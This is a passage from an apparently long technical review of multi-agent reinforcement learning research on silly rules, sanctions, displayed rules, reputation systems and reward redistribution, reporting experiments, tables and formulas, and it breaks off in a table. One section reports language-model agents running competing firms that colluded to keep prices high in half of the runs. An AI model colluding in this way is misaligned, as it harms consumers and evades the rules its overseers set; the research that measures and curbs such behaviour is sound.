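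The weaker correlations may be partly because all the populations with two taboos punished a lot early on, so there was little variation in punishment between them. Even the strong correlations don't establish the cause, since populations that learn quickly in general would be better at both skills. The tests in empty rooms measure each skill more cleanly but have the same problem. A more direct experiment would give one set of agents extra practice on marked dummies, without a second taboo, and test whether their group then learned to avoid the poison sooner.

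Some of the published numbers differ from those in an earlier preprint, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021).

| Result | 2021 preprint | 2022 article |
|---|---|---|
| Stages in which two taboos raised earnings | 3rd to 5th | 4th to 6th |
| Punishment and later poisoning, one taboo | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| Punishment and later poisoning, two taboos | −0.50 (p = 0.057) | −0.39 (p = 0.15) |
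| Single-object tests, one and two taboos | −0.86 and −0.46 | −0.86 and −0.46 |

The test statistics for earnings are identical in both versions, and the preprint calls the last stage the fifth in one place and the sixth in another, so Köster and colleagues probably just renumbered the stages. The correlation with two taboos did change, and the published value gives weaker support to the explanation based on practice.

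### Harder versions of the game

The 2020 preprint includes experiments that the published article leaves out. Köster and colleagues expected a silly rule to help more when the poison was harder to identify, so they varied the delay from 50 to 150 steps and the number of berry colours from 16 to 28. They also varied the number of players from six to ten, expecting larger groups to see more offences and reach offenders sooner.

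All three settings significantly affected how much the silly rule helped. The benefit tended to be larger in harder and more crowded games, but it didn't rise steadily. When the number of players varied, for example, the benefit peaked at eight, the standard setting. The statistical tests show that the benefit differed between settings, but they don't show that it grew with difficulty.

The comparison may also exaggerate the silly rule's relative benefit in the standard game, because the researchers compared all the settings during the stages of training in which the rule had helped in that game. Adding colours both hides the poison and gives punishers less practice, since a single taboo makes only one berry in 28 an offence when there are 28 colours, compared with one in 16 in the easiest version. Either change could produce a larger benefit from the silly rule.

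In the same preprint, some populations with only one taboo learned to punish accurately and then relapsed into punishing unmarked agents, but no population with two taboos did. Each mistaken punishment takes 55 points from the group, so some of the gain in earnings may have come from avoiding these relapses rather than from avoiding the poison.

### Silly rules as a test of enforcement

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) introduced the term "silly rule" in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* for a rule that brings no direct material benefit to anyone else when a person follows it. Their example is arrow-making among the Awá of Brazil. The men keep their arrows warm in smoke and use only dark feathers, although the arrows would presumably fly just as well otherwise. The one man who uses bright feathers is mocked for it. Under this definition, the taboo on the pink berry would also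 be silly, because the poison harms only the eater. Köster and colleagues, however, call a rule important if following it improves anyone's welfare, including the follower's own.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that silly rules help in a different way, by showing people whether their group enforces its rules at all. In their model, a possible offender meets a victim and a bystander, and obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. The victim gains 1 if the offender obeys an important rule and loses 1 otherwise, but has nothing at stake under a silly rule. Members know the rules but not how many people are punishers, and they can leave the group for good. Apart from a small loss that punishers take to signal their willingness to punish, staying is worthwhile if more than half of the group are punishers.

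Suppose 60% do. A member has to observe about 96 interactions to distinguish 60% from 50% by two standard errors. If every rule is important, the member risks being harmed as a victim in all 96. If nine rules in ten are silly, only about ten carry that risk. In the model, the silly interactions are added to the important ones and don't replace them.

The researchers simulated groups of 100 people. When members were already confident that most people punished, silly rules only made members worse off and groups more likely to collapse. Silly rules helped when members were unsure and signalling took little effort. In that case, when nine in ten interactions concerned silly rules, about 75% of groups survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising. When only 40% of people punished, so that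 members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

In the 2018 model, silly rules give members more evidence about the payoffs from the important rules without changing those payoffs. Members recognise every offence perfectly, so they have no skill to practise. In the foraging game, a silly rule changes what the other agents can do. The two explanations are compatible, but an experiment that supports one doesn't support the other.

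### Whether the taboo changed delay, noise or incentive

A taboo on the pink berry adds a penalty of 35 points that can arrive within a few steps of eating it, while the poison acts as slowly as before. If punishment is certain and comes ten steps later, the total discounted loss from eating a pink berry rises from about 22 points to about 54. The new penalty's promptness and size both make it easier to learn from than the poison.

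Agents also learned to avoid the harmless berry, whose only drawback was the punishment for eating it. This is good evidence that they respond to the new incentive. A group with a taboo on the wrong colour would presumably learn to avoid that colour and keep poisoning itself. Switching off all punishment after training would test whether agents had also learned about the poison itself. If they had, they should avoid pink berries for longer than harmless taboo ones.

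Adding the silly rule doesn't change the official penalty for eating a pink berry, but it raises the expected penalty because other agents catch more offenders, and they catch them sooner. It also gives the punishers more trials without changing the reward for each success.

Köster and colleagues measured behaviour and rewards, but not the variance of the agents' returns or policy gradients, so their results don't show that taboos work by reducing variance. More certain punishment could reduce it, but as the table of punishment chances shows, raising the chance from 10% to 50% increases variance while making the taboo much easier to learn.

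### Who writes the rules and pays the punishers

The researchers solved two difficult problems in advance. They chose the taboos themselves, knowing which berry was poisonous, and they gave punishers what they call an "exogenously determined and hefty reward". Without this reward, punishers would lose 20 points each time and mostly benefit others, so selfish agents would learn not to punish, which would be a social dilemma of its own. Agents stopped punishing fastest in the condition without a rule, where punishing never earned the reward.

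Köster and colleagues suggest that groups could motivate enforcement by punishing bystanders. If an agent that saw an offence and did nothing were also marked, they expect that other agents would learn to punish it. They didn't test this, and in their game somebody would still have to reward agents for punishing bystanders.

Vinitsky and colleagues replace the fixed rules with a classifier in each agent that learns from the group's sanctions which behaviour the group disapproves of. But agents still receive a reward for punishing, which now comes from a built-in motivation instead of the environment.

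People often punish others without being paid to, and there is some evidence that the way they enforce one norm carries over to others. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) asked 314 people in Quebec how they would react to 17 breaches of social norms. Participants could do nothing, gossip, avoid the offender or make a derogatory remark. They then saw how others had responded to 22 different breaches, where one kind of punishment made up 68% of the responses. When they judged the original 17 again, they chose that punishment more often than before.

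This only partly supports the idea that enforcement generalises, because the participants said what they would do but didn't have to do it. They also learned which punishment to use, while the agents in the foraging game had to learn how to carry one out.

### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the foraging experiment. Several later studies build on parts of it, including the altar experiment in *Altared Environments*, which keeps the reward for punishing and displays the rule.

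The closest test of compliance is *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or other public place whose regulars follow one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as queuing in a zigzag. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm while doing its own errands. Any agent that breaks the norm immediately gets a red cross that everyone can see, and the newcomer loses points for its own offences. Enforcement is perfect from the start, so the newcomer only has to learn to comply.

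Even so, many newcomers failed. The best language model, Claude Opus 5, finished its errands without an offence in 55.3% of later tests in the same place. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of tests, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its difficulty was in discovering the norm. The models learned most from their own offences, less from other agents' offences and hardly anything from seeing others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this imagined rule without penalty, and changed its mind only after receiving a penalty itself.

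Agents trained from scratch by trial and error did much worse, with success rates of 8.0% and 12.7% for two versions of a standard algorithm. One version completed all its errands when the researchers removed the penalties for offences and collisions, but only 10.7% with the penalties in place. Prompt and certain punishment can evidently suppress useful behaviour along with the offence. But these agents had only a million steps of training per norm, about a thousandth of what the foragers had.

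In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) used a less informative sanction. A language-model agent joined a group that shared its answers to exam questions only with members who followed a hidden style rule, such as replacing "because" with a made-up word. Offenders received the reply "No response." An agent that only remembered past discussions mostly failed to learn the rule. Agents with an added component for inferring norms did better, but they also copied group habits that nobody enforced, even when the researchers penalised the copying.

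The form of the sanction may explain some of this. A refusal shows only that something in a long answer was wrong, whereas a red cross appears on the offender just after the forbidden move. When *NormGym* gave all the regulars an irrelevant habit, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the norm, but it no longer scored perfectly on two of the eight norms it had previously mastered. The two studies used different models and tasks, however, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the sanction.

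An agent that could learn a taboo from other agents' compliance wouldn't need to be punished. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes agents that start with a set of possible rules and update their beliefs about which ones everyone else follows. In the foraging game, such an agent could notice that nobody eats pink berries. If the others chose colours at random, the chance of seeing 150 berries eaten with no pink ones among them would be about 0.2%. Seven other agents, each eating one berry every five steps, would eat that many in just over 100 steps. This works only after the others have learned to comply, so it could help newcomers but not the first generation.

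## Displaying the rule and recording reputations

An agent that can read a taboo doesn't have to learn it by being punished. For an agent that can't, even a perfectly consistent punishment may look random. Suppose that a group approves of planting berries of one colour out of three, picks that colour at random for each episode, and fines an agent 10 for planting any other. Let c be the approved colour. The variance of the fine F after action a splits into

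Var(F | a) = E[ Var(F | a, c) | a ] + Var( E[F | a, c] | a )

The action and the approved colour together determine the fine, so the first term is zero. All of the variance (22.2) comes from not knowing c. An agent that can't see c faces an average fine of 6.7 whichever colour it plants, so the signal variance is zero and it has nothing to learn from. An agent that can see c knows the fine for each colour and can avoid being fined, even though the fines are the same.

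But if the group always approves of red, displaying the rule adds no information that an agent couldn't get from the fines by trial and error.

### Classification institutions

A public rule can also change what the punishers do. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast model a group without police, where ordinary members do the punishing. A seller deals separately with two buyers, and only a boycott by both deters it from cheating. Each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating, so to act together they need a classification institution, such as a guild, a court or the village elders. The institution publicly sorts behaviour into wrongful and acceptable, but doesn't need power to enforce its rulings.

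Suppose the seller saves 2 by cutting a corner and loses 5 if both buyers boycott it. If each buyer independently objects to half of all shortcuts, a shortcut leads to a joint boycott a quarter of the time. The expected loss is 1.25, so cutting the corner is profitable. If an institution declares the shortcut wrongful and both buyers act on the ruling, the seller is certain to lose 5, so cutting the corner is no longer profitable. The ruling makes the sanction predictable, but it also quadruples the average sanction, which gives the seller a new incentive.

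A buyer who boycotts a seller loses out, even if the seller never cheated that buyer. In the model, buyers join in because if one refused, everyone would conclude that collective punishment had broken down, and that buyer would lose its protection too. This requires rulings that are stable, so that joining a boycott now helps secure protection later, and open and impersonal enough that each buyer expects to benefit. Hadfield and Weingast prove that such an equilibrium can exist, but they don't model how a group would reach it, which is the hard part for learning agents.

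### The altar experiment

In *Altared Environments* (2024), Rakshit Trivedi and colleagues, including Hadfield, put a classification institution into a grid world. Sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Eating a berry earns an agent 1 point, or 2 if the berry is its favourite colour, which is red for eight agents and green for the other eight. Planting earns nothing, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to the others.

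Berries ripen at a rate proportional to the share of the most common colour. If the agents eat whatever is ripe, an all-red field yields about 3.4 times as many points as an equal mix, because berries ripen three times as fast and are worth slightly more on average. Even agents that prefer green do better with an all-red field than with the mix.

Each agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted, and may turn grey when it eats. Agents can zap one another, and the target always loses 10 points. The three conditions differ in what the punisher gets and what it can see.

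| Condition | Punisher's payoff for zapping a red agent | Punisher's payoff for zapping any other agent | Can agents see the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | 0 | 0 | There is no rule |
| Hidden rule | −10 | +10 | No |
| Altar | −10 | +10 | Yes, after visiting the altar |

The hidden rule works as in the foraging game, where the environment rewards agents for justified punishments. The altar is a patch in the middle of the map that shows the approved colour.

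With free sanctioning, the agents never settled on a colour. In both the hidden-rule and altar groups, more than 95% of the berries ended up red. The altar group reached that share sooner and earned more throughout training. By the 400th training iteration, most of its agents had stopped free-riding or planting other colours, but many hidden-rule agents had not. Incorrect punishments became rarer in both groups. Correct punishments became more frequent in the altar group, whereas the hidden-rule agents largely stopped punishing.

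It isn't clear why the altar helped. It showed red in every episode, so agents couldn't use it to work out which of several rules was in force. Trivedi and colleagues conjecture that the agents learned to connect the picture with the rewards for punishing correctly. But agents with the hidden rule received the same rewards, and they could see the colour of everyone they punished.

The altar agents also had a memory slot, which was empty at first and stored the picture once they stepped on the altar. Agents in the other conditions had no slot, so the experiment changed the learner as well as its environment. A fairer comparison would give the hidden-rule agents a slot and a meaningless picture to store in it. Changing the approved colour between episodes would also show whether agents use the display.

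The published reward curves include berries eaten and zaps received, but not the points agents lost and gained by punishing. The altar agents punished more by the end, so subtracting the 10 points a punisher loses with each zap would narrow their lead. Some of their punishments may also not have been useful, because an agent can turn grey just by eating, and whoever zaps it then gains 10 points even if nearly the whole field is already red.

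### Learning the rule from public sanctions

A group can also publish its sanctions and let agents work out the rule. Vinitsky and colleagues did this in a similar berry game, without an altar or an official colour. Each agent had a classifier that used the scene just before a possible zap to predict whether the group would zap. An agent that zapped gained a small internal reward, α, if its classifier had predicted a zap, and lost β if it hadn't. In most of the experiments, the penalty for a mistaken punishment (β) was twice the reward for a justified one (α).

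This produces a bandwagon effect: if agents happen to zap planters of green slightly more often early in training, the classifiers learn the pattern, the internal rewards strengthen it, and planting green becomes less and less attractive. In 20 runs, the most common colour covered more than half the field on average, and agents earned more than ordinary learners even after subtracting the penalties they received. They didn't punish less overall, so the gain must have come from whom they punished.

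Vinitsky and colleagues tested how much public sanctions mattered in a version of Clean Up where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to remove. Agents that learned only from sanctions they witnessed themselves earned more than ordinary learners, but less than agents that saw all sanctions. This fits a sampling argument. If an agent witnesses one sanction in 16, publishing them all gives it 16 times as much data and cuts the error in its estimate of what the group punishes by a factor of four.

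The classifiers had to stop learning after 50 million steps. When they kept learning, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell back, possibly because once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops predicting the group's disapproval. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but agents then can't recognise later changes to the norm.

### Rules for language-model agents

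Real communities often contain several would-be authorities, and a newcomer has to find out which one the others obey. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) simulated a village where, in each round, chieftains announce which of five fruits everyone should harvest. The other villagers follow fixed scripts and criticise anyone who harvests the wrong fruit. The newcomer is a GPT-4 agent told to be a good citizen.

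Its normative module, an added component, assesses whether the villagers and each chieftain would criticise each possible action. It then gives more weight to chieftains whose judgements match the villagers' reactions, using the standard weighted majority algorithm. In a simple version, every chieftain starts with a weight of 1, the agent follows the weighted majority, and a chieftain's weight halves after each wrong prediction. Whenever the majority is wrong, the total weight falls by at least a quarter. If one of four chieftains is always right, the total can't fall below 1, so the agent makes at most four mistakes.

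When the villagers all obeyed the same chieftain, the agent with the module harvested that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time, while an agent without the module often failed to settle on it. When there was one chieftain whom everybody ignored, the agent without the module kept obeying despite the criticism. The agent with the module also obeyed when there was only one other villager, but it almost completely stopped when there were five. Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times. The harvest also had no payoffs, so the experiment tests whether an agent can identify an authority but not whether following one would be beneficial.

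Results on newer, harder tests are less encouraging. In Wynn and colleagues' test, a newcomer had to discover a debating group's hidden style rule. They compared four kinds of module across 48 such rules. One rewrites the newcomer's answer to resemble the group's. The others first put the rule into words, contrast accepted answers with rejected ones, or model what each member believes. Success depended heavily on the type of rule and on the language model running the module. Attending to sanctions somewhat reduced the copying of irrelevant habits. But when copying those habits used up a 200-word limit, the strongest model's accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half.

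*NormGym*, in which a newcomer has to discover a community's arbitrary norm, gives the clearest measure of how much displaying a rule helps. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without telling it the norm, keeping the penalties the same. The table shows the share of tests the model finished without an offence in the place where it had learned the norm.

| What the norm governs | Norm hidden | Norm stated |
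|---|---|---|
| Where an agent may go | 69.4% | 100% |
| How or when it may act | 45.5% | 84.8% |
| How agents should queue | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Who may use a shared resource | 48.5% | 84.8% |

Stating the norm helped most with queuing. Whether a step breaks a queuing norm depends on where everyone else is standing, so the penalty is harder to trace to its cause. Each figure comes from only 33 to 48 tests, but the gap for queuing is too large to be due to chance.

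Training hasn't yet compensated for hiding the rule. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. Its success rate on new norms rose from zero to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

### When the displayed rule is wrong or ignored

A displayed rule may have no effect if there is no penalty for breaking it. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models ran competing firms and chose how much of several goods to produce. The firms could keep prices high by dividing the markets between them, and they colluded severely in 50% of 90 runs. A written ban in the prompt did not reliably reduce collusion.

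In a third condition, the firms faced a public rulebook that listed offences, penalties and ways to return to good standing. A program checked the market results for signs of collusion and applied only the published penalties. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues didn't test the same penalties without a published rulebook, so the result shows that enforcement matters but not how much displaying the rules contributed to the drop.

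A display can also misstate what the group enforces. To an agent that learns from scratch, the picture on an altar has no meaning until it has been paired with rewards. In the example with three colours, an altar that matched the approved colour only by chance would be useless. An altar that never showed the approved colour would still help a little, because the agent could rule out the colour it showed and reduce its average fine from 6.7 to 5. A language model already has expectations about chieftains and written rules, which may be why GPT-4 kept obeying a chieftain whom nobody else followed.

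The group may also enforce a bad rule. If the altar showed blue, which no agent prefers, the rewards for punishing would support blue just as firmly as red. An all-blue field would still yield 2.25 times as much as an equal mix, but a third less than an all-red one. Something like this happened in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, where some groups settled on blue because of accidents early in training. Agents in those groups could not compare blue with the alternatives, since any agent that tried another colour was punished.

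### Why reputation alone doesn't produce cooperation

Displaying a rule helps agents predict which acts will bring punishment. Recording reputations lets strangers respond to acts they never saw. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether recording reputations is enough for agents to learn to cooperate.

Ten agents met in random pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner b. Each agent had a public reputation of 1 ("good") or 0 ("bad"). A central record updated these reputations after each meeting using a norm called stern judging, under which an agent earns a good reputation by cooperating with good partners and defecting against bad ones. In evolutionary models, where agents copy successful neighbours, this norm produces around 70% cooperation at b = 5.

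The agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q of the return from each action a in each state s. After receiving a reward r and moving to state s′, the agent updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here β is the learning rate. At b = 5, the agents cooperated only slightly more than under a norm that gave everyone a bad reputation whatever they did. Even at b = 10, cooperation reached just about 40%.

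The reason is that a good reputation brings no benefit until other agents respond to it. Let d be the chance that the next partner cooperates only with good agents. As in the earlier model of reputation among strangers, cooperating with a good partner is worthwhile only if the expected discounted benefit, γdb, exceeds the reward given up, which is 1 here. With b = 5 and γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiment, d has to exceed 0.202. At the start of training the agents act roughly at random, so d is close to zero and defecting is the better choice. As they learn to defect, they stop producing the responses that would make cooperation worthwhile. Universal defection is stable, just as stern judging is once a group has adopted it.

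Credit assignment also requires the state to include the agent's own reputation. In the update rule, the benefit of a good reputation can reach the act that earned it only through the value of the next state, s′. If s′ omits the agent's own reputation, it looks the same whether or not the agent cooperated, and cooperating appears to be a pure loss. Anastassacos and colleagues at one point describe the state as the partner's reputation alone, but they classify the learned strategies by both agents' reputations, so the agents presumably saw both.

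### Two remedies

The first remedy was to add fixed agents that always cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. Cooperation rose suddenly once these agents made up 20% of the group. The condition above explains why, since cooperating loses an average of 0.45 with one fixed agent among nine possible partners but gains 0.10 with two. The fixed agents also determine which label means "good". Without them, a group could cooperate just as well by helping only those with a reputation of 0, since stern judging would then give everyone a 0.

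The second remedy was an introspective reward. Each agent learned from a mixture of its actual payoff U and the payoff S that it would get from meeting a copy of itself:

R = (1 − w)U + wS

(The published formula has the two weights reversed, but the discussion of the results treats a larger weight as more introspection.) Two copies that cooperate earn b − 1 each, and two that defect earn nothing. For an agent that treats everybody alike, cooperating therefore earns more than defecting whenever wb > 1, which at b = 5 means w > 0.2. This holds even if nobody looks at reputations, so introspection creates a new incentive, whereas the fixed agents make the existing reputation system work.

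| Who assigns reputations | Share of fixed agents | Introspection | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central record | 20% | None | Reliably high |
| Central record | None | Best level | Up to 75% |
| Central record | 5% | w = 0.6 | At least 90% |
| Randomly chosen agents | 50% | None | 30% among the learners |
| Randomly chosen agents | 50% | w = 0.6 | 80% |

Introspection alone stopped at 75% because it doesn't determine what the labels mean. Some agents helped only agents labelled 1, while others helped only those labelled 0. The best level of introspection is unclear because the paper gives it as 0.8 in one place and 0.6 in another.

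The last two rows of the table come from a harder version without a central record. After each meeting, a randomly chosen agent judged the two players and got no reward for judging well. With both remedies, the agents agreed on a norm about 75% of the time. This norm was simpler than stern judging, since cooperators got a good reputation and defectors a bad one, whoever their partner was.

### Later work on reputation

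The need for outside help shaped later research. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) points out that classical theory is about whether an established norm can resist invasion, and that earlier learning agents couldn't start cooperating without fixed agents or an introspective bonus. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) kept the norm fixed and had agents learn only how to act on it. Only one agent in each pair could help, so the reward for helping always came later, which made learning slightly less consistent. Agents could also see their partner's group, and inequality between groups could emerge even when agents cooperated.

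Other researchers have changed how agents learn. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learn to assign reputations themselves, and an agent's reputation contributes to its own reward. Agents sometimes disagreed about an individual's reputation, which helped or hindered cooperation depending on how strong the temptation to defect was. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation carries no reward. Agents with a low reputation learn mainly from their own experience, while agents with a high reputation give more weight to information from their neighbours, and this is enough to promote cooperation.

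*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* uses language-model agents and replaces the central record with public gossip, without fixed altruists or a central observer. These agents have an advantage over Q-learners because they were trained on a lot of text about good and bad reputations, so they don't have to learn from their rewards which label means good and which means bad.

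## Changing payoffs through incentives, transfers and reward redistribution

A designer can also change the agents' rewards directly, instead of relying on the agents to punish offenders or remember reputations. Some changes only make the best policies easier to find, without changing which policies are best, while others give agents a new reason to cooperate.

### Shaping that keeps the best policies

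Potential-based shaping gives an agent a bonus when its situation improves and takes the bonus back when the situation gets worse. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state s, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the state changes from s to s′. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

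Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential of all final states to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. No action can change the starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

In a river-cleaning game without discounting, the potential could be 10 when the river is clean and 0 when it is completely dirty. Cleaning the river from 40% to 50% clean then brings an immediate bonus of 1, which the agent loses when the river gets dirty again or the episode ends. A plain reward of 1 for every tenth of the river cleaned would be riskier, because an agent could earn it repeatedly by letting the river get dirty and cleaning it again.

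The result also holds for several learners. *TAR²* (Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, 2025) restates a 2011 theorem that if every agent's bonus has this form, the game keeps the same Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Bonuses of any other form change the equilibria of at least some games. Bonuses of this form therefore can't help if mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because it will remain the only one.

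Shaping doesn't remove much noise either. The same cancellation turns the return from step t, Gₜ, into Gₜ − Φ(sₜ). This is equivalent to subtracting a baseline, so the variance from events after the action remains. Shaping is more useful to agents that judge an action by the next few rewards plus an estimate of the rest, because the bonus arrives long before the estimate becomes accurate.

### Spreading a team reward over steps and agents

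TAR² is a method for teams that receive a single reward R at the end of an episode. It divides R among all the steps and all the agents:

rᵢ,ₜ = wᵢ,ₜ × vₜ × R

Here vₜ is the share of the team's reward assigned to step t, and wᵢ,ₜ is agent i's share of that step's reward. If the team earns 10, and a step gets 30% of that, and an agent gets half of the step's reward, the agent receives 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for that step. Unlike difference rewards, this method doesn't require a simulator or a default action.

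A neural network learns from past episodes how to divide the team's reward by predicting contributions that add up to it. The network takes the final outcome as an input, so in soccer it can value the same pass differently depending on whether a goal followed. Training also requires it to predict each agent's action at each step, which encourages it to track which agent did what.

Kapoor and colleagues tested TAR² on three football tasks and three battles in a simplified version of StarCraft, with MAPPO as the learning algorithm. In all six, agents earned more with TAR² than with four other ways of dividing the reward, including an equal split. In football, TAR² matched or beat hand-designed rewards given at every step. Learning became slower or less steady when the researchers removed the final outcome, action prediction, or the rule that the shares must add up to the team's reward. They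 argue mathematically that poor credit assignment raises the variance of the policy gradient, but they didn't measure that variance.

The claim that TAR² preserves the best policies is doubtful. Kapoor and colleagues present TAR² as potential-based shaping, but the "potential" in their proof depends on the reward for the whole episode, not just on the state. The bonuses therefore add up to the agent's share of the team reward, which the agent can influence, instead of cancelling.

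Suppose one plan earns the team a reward of 10 and gives an agent a 20% share, while another earns the team 9 and gives the agent 60%. In the proof, the agent receives the team reward plus its share, which comes to 12 for the first plan and 14.4 for the second, so it would learn the plan that is worse for the team. Accurate shares may make such cases rare, but the method does not rule them out.

TAR² also needs a team reward to divide. Pooling the agents' rewards to create one in a social dilemma would add a new incentive.

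### A planning agent that anticipates learning

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* uses a planning agent to create new incentives for learners. The planner observes the state and every learner's action, then adds a payment or fine to each learner's reward. It aims to maximise V, the sum of the learners' expected returns from the original game. Baumann (2022) describes the planner in detail in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*.

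Payments and fines don't count towards V, so they can raise it only by changing what the learners learn. The planner therefore predicts the learners' next update. Learner i, with parameters θᵢ and learning rate ηᵢ, will change its parameters by

Δθᵢ = ηᵢ ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ)

where Vᵢ is its expected return from the game and Vᵢᵖ its expected return from the planner. For small updates, this raises V by about Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∇ᵢV. The planner adjusts its own parameters in the direction that makes this sum larger:

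Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV

The term ∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ measures how the planner can redirect learner i's update, and ∇ᵢV measures how much a change in learner i's behaviour helps the group.

In Baumann's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector earns 4 against a cooperator, who gets nothing. Whatever the other learner does, cooperating lowers a learner's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so the group gains 2. Suppose a simple planner adds x to a learner's reward each time it cooperates, and the learner cooperates with probability p. For this learner, the expression above equals 2ηp²(1 − p)². This is positive, so the planner raises x, and once x exceeds 1 the learner does better by cooperating.

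The expression is about 360 times larger at p = 0.25, where Baumann's learners started, than at p = 0.01. A planner introduced after the learners had settled on defection would therefore learn very slowly, for the same reason that an agent learns slowly about helping when it rarely helps.

Baumann trained two learners for 4,000 episodes in each of three games, with and without the planner, and repeated this ten times. He then switched the planner off for another 4,000 episodes. The table shows the probability that both learners cooperated at the end of each phase.

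| Game | Reason to defect | Without planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Greed and fear | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | Greed | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | Fear | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the Stag Hunt, a learner does better by cooperating if the other cooperates more than half the time. Learners that start out cooperating 25% of the time drift into defection, but once the planner gets them to cooperate, each has a reason to continue without payments. In the prisoner's dilemma, learners have no reason to cooperate once the payments stop. Mutual cooperation is also unstable in Chicken, because a learner whose partner cooperates does better by defecting, although the ten runs varied widely.

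The planner mattered less in Chicken than the percentages suggest. Without it, one learner usually cooperated while the other defected, and together they earned 5.5 points, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation.

These results came from a planner that had access to the learners' parameters and exact expected returns. When it instead estimated the returns from sampled play, mutual cooperation fell to 61% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52% in Chicken, but stayed at 96% in the Stag Hunt. The average payment per round rose four- to elevenfold. This suggests that noise makes incentives harder to design, but Baumann measured only cooperation, total reward and payments, not variance in the learners' returns.

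The planner also had limited success in the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coins of two colours on a small grid. An agent earns 1 point for each coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Over 250,000 episodes, the agents cooperated somewhat more than selfish agents would, but the five runs differed greatly. In one run, an agent did worse than it would have if both had taken every coin.

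### The designer's own credit assignment problem

Yang, Wang and colleagues found that Baumann's method became numerically unstable in games with more than one state (*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). They also explained why an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm is poorly suited to designing incentives. An incentive changes the agents' behaviour only after they have updated their policies, so the total reward in the episode where they receive it doesn't show whether it worked.

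The algorithm lets the agents update their policies and play a new episode. It then uses the chain rule to compute the gradient of that episode's total reward with respect to the incentives, working back through the policy updates. Researchers call a gradient that passes through another learning step a meta-gradient.

The researchers tested the meta-gradient algorithm in a game called Escape Room. In one version, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if two of the five agents pull a lever, which costs each of them 1. The other three can then earn a total of 30, while the two lever-pullers lose a total of 2. The designer has to pay each lever-puller slightly more than 1, so the best possible total after subtracting these payments is about 26. The meta-gradient algorithm reached this total, and also the best total in a game with ten agents. An ordinary reinforcement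 learning designer succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed the researchers had used to tune it.

In a two-player version of Clean Up, the algorithm learned to reward one agent for cleaning while the other picked apples. With the ordinary designer, both agents rushed for the apples. Here too, the researchers measured total reward but not the variance of the agents' returns.

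### How much reward agents need to share

Agents can also create incentives for one another by sharing their rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each of n agents keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others:

R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

The self-interest level s* is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. A low level means agents have to share a lot before their interests match the group's. At s = 1/n, where n is the number of agents, everybody receives the same team reward.

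In Baumann's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating changes a learner's reward after the exchange by 3(1 − s) − s = 3 − 4s, which is positive if s is below 0.75. If the exchange is only just large enough to make cooperation worthwhile, the gain is so small that cooperation is very hard to learn. In the table, each agent's reward includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 5, and the two-standard-error rule is the same as before.

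| Share each agent keeps | Average gain from cooperating | Trials needed of each action |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1 | 200, to learn to defect |
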